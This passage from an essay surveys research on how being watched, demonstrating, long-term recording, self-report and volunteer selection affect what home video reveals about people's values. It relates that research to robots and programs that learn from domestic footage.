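At the soap schools, pupils cleaned their hands more often when an observer and a camera were both present than when only one was, and adding either had about the same effect. At the sanitiser schools, adding the second form of monitoring made no difference, perhaps because most pupils already cleaned their hands, or because using sanitiser took less than half as long as washing with soap. Pupils were monitored in some way on every day of the study, so it can't show what they do when nobody is checking.

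The teachers reacted to the camera too. One explained that they made sure the tank had water in it when the camera was present. A program that infers values from behaviour normally takes the surroundings as given and interprets people's choices in light of them, but here the camera's presence had changed what the pupils were able to choose. Similarly, a family filmed at home could appear to prefer fresh vegetables to toast because the father went shopping the day before.

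Cameras may still change behaviour less than human observers do. Pickering and colleagues cite an American intensive care unit where video showed staff cleaning their hands less than 10% of the time, while observers standing in the same unit recorded 60%.

*Through babies' eyes* (Lee, Skinner and colleagues, 2017) used head cameras to compare how mothers behaved with and without a researcher present. The 15 mothers were recruited through a University of Bristol email list, and all had at least one degree. Each mother first played with her baby on a mat for 11 minutes while both wore head cameras and a researcher filmed them. She then kept the cameras for about a week and recorded more sessions without the researcher. Coders counted what the researchers called less sensitive behaviour, such as being distracted, criticising the baby, or stopping the baby from reaching a toy.

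This happened 0.13 times a minute with the researcher in the room, or about once every eight minutes, and 1.04 times a minute when the mothers were alone. The average difference was 0.90 (95% confidence interval 0.5 to 1.2). Sensitive behaviour such as comforting and encouraging barely changed, at 1.35 times a minute with the researcher and 1.24 without. The researcher's presence seems to have suppressed impatience without adding much warmth.

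However, the mothers' own recordings included mealtimes, and feeding an eight-month-old probably involves more thwarting than playing on a mat. Lee and colleagues say they cannot separate the effect of the researcher's absence from that of the change in situation. The mothers also wore head-mounted cameras throughout, so the study measures the effect of the researcher but not of the camera. Without the cameras, they may have been even less patient.

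An apparent reaction to the camera sometimes has more to do with when people choose to film. In *Day by day, hour by hour*, Bergelson, Amatuni and colleagues (2018) recorded 44 American babies at six and seven months. Each month they made an hour-long video and an audio recording of up to 16 hours of each baby, leaving the house both times. They counted the concrete nouns the babies heard, such as "shoe" and "spoon", and on most measures found two to four times as many per minute on video as on audio.

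Most of the gap came from the choice of hour rather than from parents talking more for the camera. Bergelson and colleagues compared each family's video session with the same clock hour from its day of audio. Eight of their twelve measures did not differ significantly between the two hours, and the other four were higher in the audio hour. Parents had presumably scheduled the filming for a time when the baby would be lively, which is also when people talk to babies more.

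The video still had some oddities. Questions contained 26% of its nouns, compared with 21% in the matching audio hour. "Hat" and "camera" were among its ten most common nouns, because the babies needed coaxing to wear the equipment. About half of the babies heard no nouns from their fathers on video, compared with 27% in the matching audio hour, probably because filming took place on weekdays, when most of the fathers were at work. A model trained on the videos might wrongly learn that fathers say little to babies. The parents knew about both recorders, and the comparison can't separate the effect of using video from that of recording for only an hour.

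Frances Gardner's 2000 review of research on parents and children was more reassuring. *Through each other's eyes* (Wright, Pearson and colleagues, 2024) describes it as finding no evidence of reactivity in audio-recorded assessments, but adds that the evidence did not compare sessions with and without a researcher. This is compatible with what Lee and colleagues found, because families may well forget an audio recorder but still behave differently when a researcher is present.

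People can also react to being studied when no new device is installed in their homes. In a household electricity trial that Daniel Schwartz and colleagues published in 2013, some customers received postcards saying that they were in a study of electricity use, with no advice or incentive. These customers cut their use by 2.7%, then went back to their old level once the postcards stopped. Their meters had been running all along, but the postcards made them think about the meters.

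### The Hawthorne effect

Researchers often call all of these changes the Hawthorne effect. The name comes from a telephone equipment factory at Hawthorne, near Chicago, where the output of a group of closely supervised workers rose during studies between 1924 and 1933. The original evidence is not very good, and a later reanalysis of the factory's lighting experiments found only weak signs of the effect.

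*Systematic review of the Hawthorne effect* (McCambridge, Witton and Elbourne, 2014) collected 19 studies that had set out to measure the effect, nearly all in health research. Twelve found a statistically significant effect of some kind. Across the eight studies in which people were observed or knew they were being studied, the combined odds ratio was 1.21, where 1 would mean that being studied made no difference. A ratio of 1.21 is enough to raise a behaviour from 50% to about 55%. In the randomised trials alone, the ratio was 1.06, with a confidence interval that included 1.

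The raw percentages from the Kenyan soap schools give an odds ratio of about 1.45 for adding a camera. The invented jump from 50 evenings of reading to 70 would correspond to an odds ratio of 2.33, much larger than the usual effect in these studies.

Berkhout, Berbra and colleagues (2022) wrote *Defining and evaluating the Hawthorne effect in primary care* after a puzzling result in their own trial of whether waiting-room posters persuade people to get a flu vaccine. Vaccination rose by about 3% both with and without posters, while it fell in the surrounding district. Their review pooled 15 studies and found an odds ratio of 1.41. The ratio was 1.79 in the seven weakest studies but 1.04 in the eight better ones, which is barely distinguishable from no effect.

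This does not show that cameras at home are harmless. The 15 studies measured outcomes such as pain, falls, blinking and school enrolment, and people cannot choose to feel less pain because a researcher is watching. Some studies compared people who consented to a study with people who refused, which measures selection bias rather than reactivity. Berkhout and colleagues also excluded studies on hospital wards, where much of the research on hand hygiene takes place. An earlier review of that research, which they cite, found effects from −6.9% to 65.3%.

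McCambridge and colleagues concluded that there is no single Hawthorne effect and that the size of any effect depends heavily on the task and the setting. This seems right, since the large effects in this section involve behaviour people can change at once if they want to, like picking up the soap or not snapping at a baby. Much of the behaviour a value-learning program would look for in domestic video can be changed just as easily.

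Reactivity may fade as people get used to being observed, but measured evidence of this is limited. Ram and colleagues sent observers to nine of their households on three consecutive days. The sensors recorded an average of 8.1 uses of soap on the first day, 7.6 on the second and 3.5 on the third. The drop from the first day to the third is consistent with habituation, but with only nine households it was not statistically significant. Most other evidence on habituation comes from people's own accounts of living with cameras.

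### What the change says about norms

In most of these studies, people shifted towards behaviour they could expect the watcher to approve of. They used more soap and less electricity, and were more patient with their babies. The usual explanation is that people guess what researchers expect and conform to it. McCambridge and colleagues point out that the studies they reviewed had not tested this, and that many of those that found no effect fit the explanation just as well. One study followed teenagers' smoking at a time when about a quarter smoked regularly and a quarter did not smoke, so it's hard to say which norm they would have been conforming to.

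If the explanation is broadly correct, watched behaviour might be poor evidence of people's habits but still good evidence of their norms, meaning what they think they ought to do. A robot that learned from filmed parents would learn how they act when on their best behaviour, which many people would prefer.

The Boltzmann model helps to show what such a program could learn. Add a term A for the effect of an audience, so that

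ln(P/(1 − P)) = bD + A,

where A is zero when nobody is watching. With footage of both kinds, a program can find A by subtraction. At the Kenyan soap schools, adding the camera moved the left-hand side from −0.58 to −0.20, so the camera's contribution was about 0.37. Its positive sign suggests that the pupils, or their teachers, thought that clean hands were what the camera was there for. With only the watched footage, any increase in A could equally well be an increase in D. So the evidence about norms lies mainly in the difference between watched and unwatched behaviour, and a company that has only the watched half can't calculate it.

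Even if we know A, we can't tell from it whether the watcher led someone to do what she endorses or only what she thinks the watcher wants. There is some evidence that being watched can remind people of what they already want to do. One Kenyan teacher described the camera as a spy that makes you wash your hands when you would have forgotten. In a later survey, the electricity customers' answers also suggested that the postcards had mainly made them more aware of their electricity use.

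The Bangladeshi data suggest that the families who changed most when watched were the ones who knew the hygiene advice, though the numbers are tiny. In one group, three of the six reactive households said that they considered a child's stools dirty, and none of the other 18 did. In the other group, all six reactive households said that covering food helps to prevent diarrhoea, compared with half of the rest. Even if these families did know the advice, they may not have agreed with it.

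A norm will also be missing from the footage if people don't expect the watcher to care about it. Caregivers in Halder's survey almost never washed with soap before eating, even with a fieldworker in the room. Someone paid to film their chores will probably guess that the watcher is a robotics company that wants steady hands and a clear view of the towel. Footage made to please that company would show a good deal about how to fold towels for a camera, but it might show very little about how to treat the other people in the house.

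Even in a home without a camera, people can be watched by family or guests. At the Kenyan schools, pupils cleaned their hands 48% of the time when alone and 71% when another pupil was there. Much of that gap came from differences between the schools. After adjusting for them, the researchers found that another pupil's presence raised hand cleaning by about 14%. A parent who is patient at dinner because the grandparents are visiting is also reacting to being watched, but few people would say that her behaviour that evening isn't really hers.

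### Showing and doing

People who know that someone is learning from them may try to teach as well as behave well. In *Showing versus Doing*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016) compared people demonstrating a task with people simply doing it. They built a mathematical model of how a good teacher would demonstrate, and in two experiments people's demonstrations changed in the way the model predicted. Standard inverse reinforcement learning programs also learned better from the demonstrations than from ordinary performance of the task, even though they are built on the assumption that the person is just doing the task.

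For example, imagine a mother putting away a sharp knife. She may want to keep it from her toddler or only want a clear worktop. The drawer is closer, but the high shelf is safer. Suppose that when she is just doing the chore, a mother who cares about safety uses the drawer 60% of the time and the shelf 40%, while one who cares only about tidiness uses the drawer 95% of the time and the shelf 5%.

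A robot that starts out thinking the two aims equally likely can apply Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence. If it sees her use the shelf, the probability that she cares about safety becomes

0.40/(0.40 + 0.05) = 0.89.

If it sees her use the drawer, the probability is 0.60/(0.60 + 0.95) = 0.39.

Suppose that she does care about safety and wants the robot to know it. In a simple model of teaching, she chooses each action in proportion to the probability that the robot would then assign to her real aim. She uses the shelf about 70% of the time (0.89/(0.89 + 0.39)), up from 40%. Even if the robot doesn't realise that she is teaching, the probability it assigns to her real aim after one demonstration averages 0.74, compared with 0.59 if she had just been doing the task.

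But the same robot would be wrong about her habits. With b = 1, using the shelf 70% of the time implies that she prefers it by about 0.8, while her ordinary behaviour implies that she prefers the drawer by 0.41. The demonstration is better evidence of her goal than her ordinary behaviour is, but it is less reliable for judging how much effort she usually puts into it.

A robot could also make the opposite mistake of believing she was teaching when she wasn't, and so read too much into an ordinary evening. If it saw her drop the knife in the drawer, it would reason that a teacher who cared about safety would probably have used the shelf, and its estimate of the probability that she cares would fall to 0.26 instead of 0.39. Ho, Cushman and colleagues argue that demonstration of this kind depends on a shared understanding that the actor means to convey something. A pause or an exaggerated movement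 can carry meaning when that understanding exists, but otherwise a pause may just mean that someone is trying to remember where the lid is.

Paid contributors and their clients do share an understanding, but it concerns movement and not what the contributor cares about.

There is some evidence that people use their behaviour to teach an AI system values when they know it is learning. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and neither gets anything if the other rejects the offer. According to WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, the five experiments had roughly 200 to 300 participants each and the sums ranged from $1 to $6. Participants who thought their decisions would train an AI system held out for fair splits more often, even when this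 cost them money.

This experiment is the closest to filming at home for a robotics company, and it supports the idea that people set a better example when they are training an AI system. It is less clear what that example reveals about their values. A participant who turns down $1 out of $6 may value fairness more than her everyday choices suggest. She may also think that machines should be fairer than people, or expect to bargain with one some day. The change persisted after the researchers told participants that their decisions were no longer training anything, so a company could not assume that behaviour returns to normal as soon as it stops collecting data.

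### Assistance games

Russell's assistance game is a formal model of a person who knows that a machine is learning from her. The two players, a person and a robot, receive the same reward, but only the person knows what it depends on. The robot starts with a probability for each possibility, watches what she does, and acts. Because they share the reward, she has a reason to be informative, and the robot has a reason to take that into account when interpreting her actions.

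The mother with the knife can play this game. She may slightly prefer the drawer because the shelf is worth 1 to her in safety, but reaching it takes 1.41 in effort. The robot can reach the shelf without effort, so she would like it to use the shelf. Suppose the robot watches her tonight and then puts the knife away itself for the next 30 evenings, acting on whichever aim seems more likely. If she uses the drawer, the robot will infer that she only wants a tidy worktop and use the drawer too. If she uses the shelf, so will the robot. By using the shelf to teach the robot, she loses 0.41 tonight but gains 30 in safety over the following 30 evenings.

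So she should use the shelf tonight, although she normally wouldn't. A mother who cared only about tidiness would have no reason to reach up. If the robot understands all this, one evening is enough for it to tell which aim she has. A thousand hours of her ordinary evenings could also have settled that, but a robot that simply copied them would have put the knife in the drawer most of the time.

This is a strong reason to let people know that a machine is learning from them. But telling them helps only if they have a fair idea of how the robot will interpret their actions and benefit when it gets things right. The first condition is demanding even for engineers, and most paid domestic video doesn't meet the second. Sriramyachandra, who films herself slicing mangoes in Chennai, earns the same whatever a robot learns from her, and the 30 evenings of help would go to whoever buys the robot.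 She has no reason to reach for the shelf unless the client asks her to.

People may not teach by example even when they have a reason to. *Show or Tell?* (2020) describes a cooperative game in which some participants could teach a learner only by demonstrating. Most played as well as they could, and their scores did not differ significantly from those of people playing alone. The researchers found no clear sign of teaching tricks, such as collecting a single object to show what it was worth. Similar scores don't prove that the demonstrators made no effort to teach, and in some games playing well may be the best way to teach. Other participants could type messages to the learner instead, and they wrote things like "top left corner is the best".

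## Long recordings of family life

Most of the experiments on watched behaviour covered only a few minutes or hours at a time. Other researchers have recorded families for days, and in a few cases for years, to see parts of home life that people find hard to describe when asked. Nobody paid these families to do particular chores, so their recordings are much closer than most commercial footage to what a value-learning program would need.

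### Housework and attention in Los Angeles

In 2002, the Center on Everyday Lives of Families at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) began filming 32 middle-class households in which both parents worked outside the home. Elinor Ochs, the anthropologist who led the project, said in an early UCLA announcement that she wanted a sense of one week in each family's life.

The researchers visited each family on two weekdays and over a weekend (Klein, Graesch and Izquierdo, 2009, *Children and Chores*). Two of them filmed while a third walked through the house every ten minutes with a handheld computer, noting where everyone was and what they were doing. Klein and colleagues used these notes to work out who did the housework in the 30 families with a mother and a father. Mothers were doing housework 27% of the times they were observed, fathers nearly 15% and children less than 3%. In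 some families the observers never saw a child do a chore, while in others the children did as much as 28% of the work.

The researchers later interviewed 52 of the children, who generally named more tasks than the observers had seen them do. The youngest children did the least, though they listed many responsibilities. Some children described a traditional split, with girls cleaning indoors and boys working in the yard, but the observations didn't support this.

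Part of the gap may come from the method. If a girl takes two minutes to make her bed every morning, an observer who checks every ten minutes will see her doing it about once in five days. She could truthfully list the task and still rarely be recorded doing it. Klein and colleagues say that their comparison doesn't measure how accurate the children's answers were. The word "chore" also caused confusion. One boy said he didn't really have any, then explained that he made his bed, vacuumed, and helped with the laundry and the car.

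The video also caught moments too brief for most people to mention in an interview. Campos, Graesch and colleagues (2009), in *Opportunity for Interaction?*, studied 44 occasions when a parent came home from work to find family already there. They coded the first two minutes, and about three-quarters of the behaviour they coded happened in the first 30 seconds. At least one child greeted the parent warmly every time. But individual children ignored their fathers or barely looked up in 38% of cases, compared with 22% for mothers. Fathers usually got home later, when the children were already busy. Only ten mothers were recorded arriving home, and the coders agreed only moderately about what counted as distraction, so the difference between parents is uncertain.

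Once everyone was home, the whole family was in the same room in 14.5% of the ten-minute rounds. In eight of the 30 families, the observers never found everyone together. Fathers were alone in a room in 39% of rounds, and couples were alone together in fewer than 10%.

The last figure leaves out the time after the children were in bed, because the researchers had stopped recording by then. Campos and colleagues acknowledge that this is when parents are most likely to have time alone together. A program that treated the recorded hours as the whole evening could infer that these couples had little interest in each other's company.

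### One child's first three years

Deb Roy, a scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, installed 11 cameras and 14 microphones in the ceilings of his house for the Human Speechome Project. He collected about 90,000 hours of video of his son's first three years. The family could turn the recording off or press an "oops" button to erase what the system had just recorded.

Roy, Frank and colleagues used these recordings in *Predicting the birth of a spoken word* (2015) to find out why the boy learned some words before others. How often he heard a word mattered less than how distinctive its setting was. He tended to learn a word earlier if adults used it mostly in one room, at one time of day or in one kind of conversation, as they might with "breakfast". His parents could have said roughly which words he knew, but could hardly have reported where and when they had used each one.

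Roy described another pattern in a 2011 talk. As the boy came close to saying a word for the first time, his parents and his nanny used it in shorter and shorter sentences. Once he could say it, their sentences grew longer again. Roy thought they did this unconsciously. If he is right, the recordings show three adults adapting to the child's learning to talk, which they surely cared about, in a way none of them could have mentioned in an interview. But the recordings come from one unusual household, and Roy already knew what the adults cared about when he interpreted them.

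### How much a day's recording can tell

The Electronically Activated Recorder is a cheaper way to study daily life. The psychologists Matthias Mehl and James Pennebaker developed it around 2000 to sample sound in short bursts, typically 30 seconds every 12.5 minutes, or about 4% of the day. The wearer can't tell when it is recording.

In *Knowing Me, Knowing You*, Vazire and Mehl (2008) tested how well people know their own habits. Participants and people close to them rated how often the participants did various everyday things, and the researchers compared both sets of ratings with four days of recordings. Friends and relatives were as accurate as the participants themselves, and each side often knew something the other had missed.

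In *Are Mexicans more or less sociable than Americans?* (2009), Ramírez-Esparza, Mehl and colleagues reported that Mexican students rated themselves as less sociable than American students did, although recordings showed the Mexicans socialising more. The two groups may have been judging themselves by different standards. If so, their self-ratings were a poor guide to their behaviour but may have revealed something about their values. For example, a student who spends every evening with friends and still thinks of herself as unsociable may believe that people ought to be very sociable.

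d'Apice, Latham and von Stumm (2019), in *A Naturalistic Home Observational Approach to Children's Language, Cognition, and Behavior*, recorded whole days instead of samples. In 107 British families, a child of two or three wore a small recorder in a pocket for three days, averaging about 15 hours a day. Software estimated how many words adults spoke nearby. The average was about 17,800 a day, and families ranged from about 5,500 to 33,500.

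Only about half of the variation in how much talk children heard each day was between families (an intraclass correlation of 0.47), although the researchers had assumed that some families were simply more talkative than others. The other half was between days in the same home. BOLD's *Measuring the tides of talk* reports that some children heard twice as many words on one day as on the next. Asking parents in an interview how much they talk to their child invites a single answer, and no single answer would have been right for many of these families.

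These figures also show how much recording a program would need to learn what is typical of one family. Suppose that r is the share of variation in a single recording that comes from lasting differences between families. If a family's ups and downs are independent of each other, averaging k recordings raises the share to

kr/(1 + (k − 1)r).

With r = 0.47 for single days, the average of three days of recording has a reliability of 0.73, and the average of a week has a reliability of 0.86. Single hours are much less informative. d'Apice and colleagues found an r of 0.14 for them, so averaging ten hours from different days would give a reliability of about 0.62.

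More footage helps with this problem if it comes from the same family. Commercial collections tend to record many people for a short time each. The first release of HubEgo-100K, for instance, has less than one hour per person.

The longest recordings support the same conclusion. *The First 1,000 Days (1kD) Project* (Raviv, Hasenfratz and colleagues, 2026) recorded 15 American homes with babies for 12 to 14 hours a day over a median of 944 days. Each household had its own stable pattern of words, which occasional recordings missed. The project covers about 170,000 hours of family life, assuming roughly 12 hours a day in each home. Its reported total of 1.18 million hours is higher because it counts every camera and microphone separately.

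### Getting used to being recorded

If being recorded affects people's behaviour less over time, the last week of a long recording should be better evidence of their ordinary behaviour than the first. Most of the evidence that the effect fades comes from participants' own reports.

Lekhuleni, Desai and colleagues (2023), in *Testing the acceptability and feasibility of video observational methodology*, asked 14 parents in Soweto, South Africa, about playing games with their children, aged 11 to 15, while both wore head cameras. Nine parents said they had been nervous at first. By the third session, participants generally felt more comfortable and thought they were behaving more naturally. But some said they had stayed aware of the camera and held back negative behaviour throughout. One mother recalled her daughter telling her to watch what she said because the researchers could hear everything.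 The sessions lasted only about 15 minutes and took place at a research site, with a different game each time, so they are a weak test of whether people would relax at home.

Semeniuk and Riesch (2011), in *Analysis of Participant Reactivity in Dyads Performing a Videotaped Conflict-Management Task*, interviewed five American mothers and their 13-year-olds. On each of six home visits, researchers had filmed them trying to settle a real disagreement. Four pairs said this had felt natural from the start or had come to feel natural, but the fifth said it never had. The mother in that pair thought she would be "less controlled, probably" in a real argument, and her child called the filmed version "kind of fake". The researchers interviewed only pairs who had reached the sixth visit, and families who disliked the camera may have dropped out before then.

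The UCLA families felt free enough to quarrel on camera. A New York Times report reprinted by the Deccan Herald describes a boy calling his father a "control freak" as the father tries to get him into his jacket. But another father, Aaron Spicker, remembered making the children's lunches on camera and thinking, "O.K., observe how this is done." The families in Raviv's study could ask for any recording to be deleted, but over about three years they had only 297 hours deleted, or roughly one hour in 4,000. This suggests they weren't very worried about the cameras. However, the cameras covered the main living areas, so a couple who wanted to argue in private could go to the bedroom.

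All this is reasonable evidence that nervousness fades, but weaker evidence that behaviour returns to normal, because people can feel at ease and still be more polite than usual. The parents whom Flameling and Mesman (2021) filmed for *Using video observation in the family context* looked at or mentioned the camera only 0.8% of the time, but they may still have behaved better than usual.

The accounts do agree that people hold back harshness longest. The mothers in Lee's study also seemed to suppress impatience when a researcher was in the room. A program could probably learn how a family cooks and divides the chores from its third week of footage, but it shouldn't infer from the same footage that the family never shouts.

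### Winks and twitches

Even when a family has forgotten the camera, the footage contains only movements and sounds. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle imagined three boys who each shut and open one eye with the same quick movement. The first has a twitch, the second is winking at a friend, and the third is making fun of the second boy's wink.

The anthropologist Clifford Geertz took up this example in his essay *Thick Description* (1973). He wrote that someone who observed the boys only as a camera does could not tell the wink from the twitch. An observer who reports only that an eyelid closed is giving a thin description. To give a thick description, in this case that a boy was signalling to his friend, the observer has to know that a wink counts as a signal and what the boys might be plotting.

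Geertz thought that meanings were public rather than private, since a wink only works if other people can understand it. A program that had seen thousands of winks and what happened after them might therefore become quite good at recognising one. Home life is harder to interpret, because what explains an act may have happened years earlier or in a room without a camera.

Researchers have to interpret behaviour to label it, even before they ask about motives. The New Jersey Families Study filmed 21 families with young children for two weeks, and its researchers had to decide how to label about 460,000 clips. In *A Report on the New Jersey Families Study's Focus Groups*, Kim (2021) gives the example of "eating". The label could cover only organised meals, or also include a child picking a Cheerio off the floor. A program trained only on organised meals might learn that families always eat together.

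Or suppose a camera records a girl clearing the table after dinner. The children in the UCLA interviews gave at least three reasons for helping at home. Caroline, eight, enjoyed it, partly because it got her out of homework. Dana, six, didn't like it but said she had to. Celia, 16, helped because her parents did "ten million more things" for her than she did for them.

The same ten seconds of video fit all three, but to help, a robot would need to know which girl it was dealing with. If it cleared the table, Dana would probably be delighted, Caroline would be sent back to her homework, and Celia might feel that she had lost one of her few ways of repaying her parents. Months of footage could help, for instance by showing whether the girl clears the table during school holidays, but asking her is the quickest way to find out.

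### The dispute over "Talk Is Cheap"

Sociologists disagree about how much researchers can learn from interview and survey answers. In *Talk Is Cheap* (2014), Colin Jerolmack and Shamus Khan argued that what people say is often a poor guide to what they do, and that researchers who rely on these methods tend to forget this. They called the mistake of inferring behaviour from talk the "attitudinal fallacy".

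A classic example of the gap between what people say and what they do comes from the 1930s, when Richard LaPiere travelled around the United States with a Chinese couple. Only one of the 251 hotels and restaurants they visited turned them away. When LaPiere later wrote to ask whether these places would accept Chinese guests, more than 90% of those that replied said no.

Jerolmack and Khan's explanation is that people act in particular situations and in response to other people, while an interview takes them out of the situation and asks for a general rule. A hotel clerk with a rule against Chinese guests may still find it hard to turn away a polite Chinese couple at the desk. Jerolmack and Khan accepted that interviews could reveal how people make sense of their lives, but to explain conduct they preferred ethnography, in which a researcher spends a long time among people and sees what they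 do.

Stephen Vaisey replied in *The "Attitudinal Fallacy" Is a Fallacy* (2014) that people's answers often do predict their behaviour. In his earlier research, how American teenagers said they would decide between right and wrong helped predict what they did more than two years later.

Both sides can be right, because people can be wrong about how much they do while their answers still show who does more. If every child claimed to do four times as much housework as they did, the child who did the most would still report the most. The UCLA data fit this only partly. The oldest children reported and did the most, but the youngest reported more than some of the older ones and did less.

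Michèle Lamont and Ann Swidler thought that asking whether talk matches conduct was too narrow. In *Methodological Pluralism and the Possibilities and Limits of Interviewing* (2014), they argued that interviews are good for other things, such as finding out how people classify each other and what sort of life they hope for. Someone may hold an ideal for years without being able to act on it, and an ethnographer could follow her all that time without noticing it.

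The difference between what parents say and what they do matters a great deal for value learning. If a mother tells an interviewer that parents shouldn't shout, and then shouts, her statement was a poor predictor of her behaviour. She may still have described what she endorses accurately, unless she was only saying what she thought the interviewer wanted to hear.

One of the Soweto mothers was sure she had been herself on camera and would tell off her child in front of it if she wanted to. She still disliked the method and told the researchers that "you can know us better through communication instead of putting cameras on our foreheads".

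### Asking people about their own footage

Some researchers combine the two by asking people about recordings of their own activity. Saadi Lahlou, a social psychologist, has participants wear a small camera at eye level as they go about their day. They then watch the footage with a researcher, who stops it to ask what they were trying to do at each point. Lahlou argues that seeing a scene from their own viewpoint helps people recall what they were thinking. He and Vlad Glăveanu used the method to study Romanian craftspeople decorating Easter eggs.

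The main advantage for a value-learning program is that the question is about a particular act. A father asked whether he likes reading to his daughter will probably give a general answer, and perhaps a flattering one. If he watches a recording of himself picking up his phone at eight o'clock on Tuesday, he can say that he was exhausted, or that he was answering his brother. The worked example lacked this information, so its record of reading could not distinguish a weak preference from a large obstacle. The researcher can then ask whether the father stands by what he did, to learn about his endorsed preference.

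His account of why he did it may be wrong even if he is sincere. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Forty per cent chose the rightmost pair and 12 per cent the leftmost. When the researchers asked for their reasons, nobody mentioned position. People who don't know why they did something seem to give whatever reason sounds plausible, and a video gives them more material for such reasons.

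They also know how things turned out. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students to estimate the chances of various outcomes. The students later tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they had to outcomes they believed had happened. A mother who watches herself letting her son go out without a coat may likewise remember having more doubts than she did if he then caught a cold.

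The camera's position also affects how people explain their own behaviour. In *Videotape and the Attribution Process*, Michael Storms (1973) filmed strangers talking in pairs and then showed some of them the recordings. Those who watched themselves tended to attribute their behaviour to their personality. Those who saw the other person again, roughly as they had during the conversation, put more weight on the situation. The father in the jacket quarrel might conclude that he is short-tempered after watching footage from a kitchen camera, but say that the boy was making everyone late after watching the same morning from a camera on his own head. A program would get different explanations of the same quarrel depending on which footage he watched, and both could be true.

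Watching recordings of oneself can be unpleasant. In one of the hospital studies that Karlsen, Sørensen and colleagues (2025) discuss in *Video recording as a data collection method in vulnerable populations*, some children watched films of themselves learning to have injections four to six months earlier. They didn't like seeing themselves scared. A parent who feels ashamed of their recorded behaviour may disown it too quickly, or defend it.

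Asking on the same day would reduce memory problems, and footage from the person's own viewpoint might help them recall what they had in mind. Neither would remove the effect of knowing the outcome. That knowledge can also change whether someone now stands by an act, although this question depends less on memory. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988), Jonathan Baron and John Hershey found that people rated the same medical decision as better when the patient did well. The mother whose son came home healthy may endorse letting him go without a coat partly because nothing went wrong.

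## Who agrees to be filmed and which footage is kept

All of these families agreed to let researchers film them, which most people refuse to do. How many refuse depends largely on what the camera will record.

### Who says yes

Struminskaya, Lugtig and colleagues asked 1,868 people in the Netherlands to share several kinds of data during an online survey (*Sharing Data Collected with Smartphone Sensors*, 2021). Two-thirds agreed to share their location, but only 15.7% agreed to film their surroundings and 12.4% to photograph the outside of their house. Almost a third of those who agreed to share their location didn't do so, and just over half of all respondents shared nothing.

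The people invited by the Dutch statistics office were unusually cooperative, since all of them had answered an earlier survey and agreed to be contacted again. Even so, only 54% accepted the new invitation, and only about 8% of everyone the office invited were willing to film. The office asked for one short video, which is much less than filming several hours of chores a day.

A promise of confidentiality made no clear difference to any of the requests, and people who worried about privacy were about as likely to film as people who didn't. People who enjoyed surveys were more willing. Struminskaya and colleagues suspect that a camera may catch irrelevant things that are too private to show, such as a messy home. The location request always came first, so question order may explain part of the gap between location and video.

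Wenz, Jäckle and Couper (2019), in *Willingness to use mobile technologies for data collection*, found the reverse in Britain, where 65% of smartphone users said they would use their phone's camera for a survey and only 39% would share their location. But the question was hypothetical and concerned taking photos or scanning barcodes, and it is easier to agree to scan a food tin than to film the kitchen. Stated willingness is also a weak guide to what people do. In earlier research that Wenz and colleagues cite, people who said they would install a survey app were only 4.4 percentage points more likely to use one.

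Fewer people agree to longer commitments. Keusch (2022), in *Non‐participation in smartphone data collection using research apps*, describes inviting 4,293 members of a German panel to install an app that would collect data from their phones for six months. According to Struminskaya and colleagues, about 16% installed it. *Shedding light on participant selection bias in Ecological Momentary Assessment (EMA) studies* reports that 29% to 39% of an internet panel agreed to take part in research that prompts people to report on their lives during the day, but estimates the rate for the general population at 5% or less.

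People may be slightly more willing to be filmed if they can turn the camera off. *Willingness to participate in geolocation-based research* mentions a French travel survey in which 30% of people agreed to carry a GPS receiver, or 35% if they could turn it off. But people who can turn off a camera at home also choose which moments it records.

The sort of person who volunteers varies from study to study. The internet panel study found that volunteers were more likely to be women, well paid, well educated and healthy. In Hungary, *Willingness of Participation in an Application-Based Digital Data Collection* found that younger people were more willing and that education made no significant difference. In the Netherlands, willingness rose slightly with age, and highly educated people were less likely than others to photograph their house. These studies asked for different things in different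 countries, so a company that used one of them to correct for who volunteers could easily make its own dataset worse. British people with small children, caring duties or long working hours were no less willing than anyone else, which is encouraging for domestic video, but they were asked about their phones and not about filming their children.

Volunteers also differ from other people in personality. For *New Evaluation of the Electronically Activated Recorder (EAR)*, Manson and Robbins (2017) paid students $50 each to wear one of these recorders for three days, and compared them with students at the same university who had only filled in a questionnaire for course credit. The wearers scored 0.38 standard deviations higher on conscientiousness. If scores follow a bell curve, the average wearer was more conscientious than about 65% of the comparison group. The wearers also scored 0.31 standard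 deviations lower on emotionality, a trait that includes anxiety and sentimentality.

Some of the gap in conscientiousness may have arisen after the students volunteered, because Manson and Robbins measured personality only in those who finished. Eight others had dropped out through lapses such as forgetting to charge the recorder. The cause of the gap hardly matters to a program learning from the recordings, since they come from more conscientious people either way. If families who film themselves are also more conscientious than others, their kitchens will be tidier than most and their arguments may be calmer.

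Research recordings of family life also tend to come from educated homes. Of the 44 babies near Rochester, New York, whose noun counts differed between video and audio, half had mothers with at least a master's degree (Skoorathota, Morton and colleagues, *6 & 7-month-olds’ Noun Input*). Parents spoke more than 79% of the object words these babies heard, but the researchers note that this figure is affected by "sampling bias due to privacy concerns". One likely reason is that researchers can't easily record a baby in day care without recording other people's children.

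### What payment changes

Commercial collectors mostly recruit with money, which attracts different people. *Self-selection biases in psychological studies* cites research in which different rewards, such as a lottery prize or a gift to charity, attracted participants with different values, which changed their results on the tasks. The wording of an advert also affects who responds. When Carnahan and McFarland advertised for "a psychological study of prison life", as the Stanford Prison Experiment had done, the people who answered were more aggressive and authoritarian than those who answered an advert that didn't mention prison life.

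An advert for filmed housework appeals most to people who already do a lot of housework and need the money. "Who else will give you 250 rupees an hour just for doing housework?" asked Sriramyachandra, the mango slicer from Chennai, in a report carried by Hürriyet Daily News. A household with two lawyers would probably not film its chores at that rate. If the two households want different things from a robot, the footage will mostly reflect what people like Sriramyachandra want.

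Accepting the money is also weak evidence that someone approves of the arrangement. In *Bengaluru market vendors hired to train AI robots that could replace them*, Kava describes how Instawork, an American staffing company, recruited shopkeepers and tailors to wear phones on headbands while they worked. They had no written contract. The pay started at 300 rupees an hour and fell to 200 within days, and some vendors heard it had dropped to 100. Sushmitha, a tailor, knew the robots might one day take her job. She said this "doesn't feel okay", but she was doing it because she was being paid.

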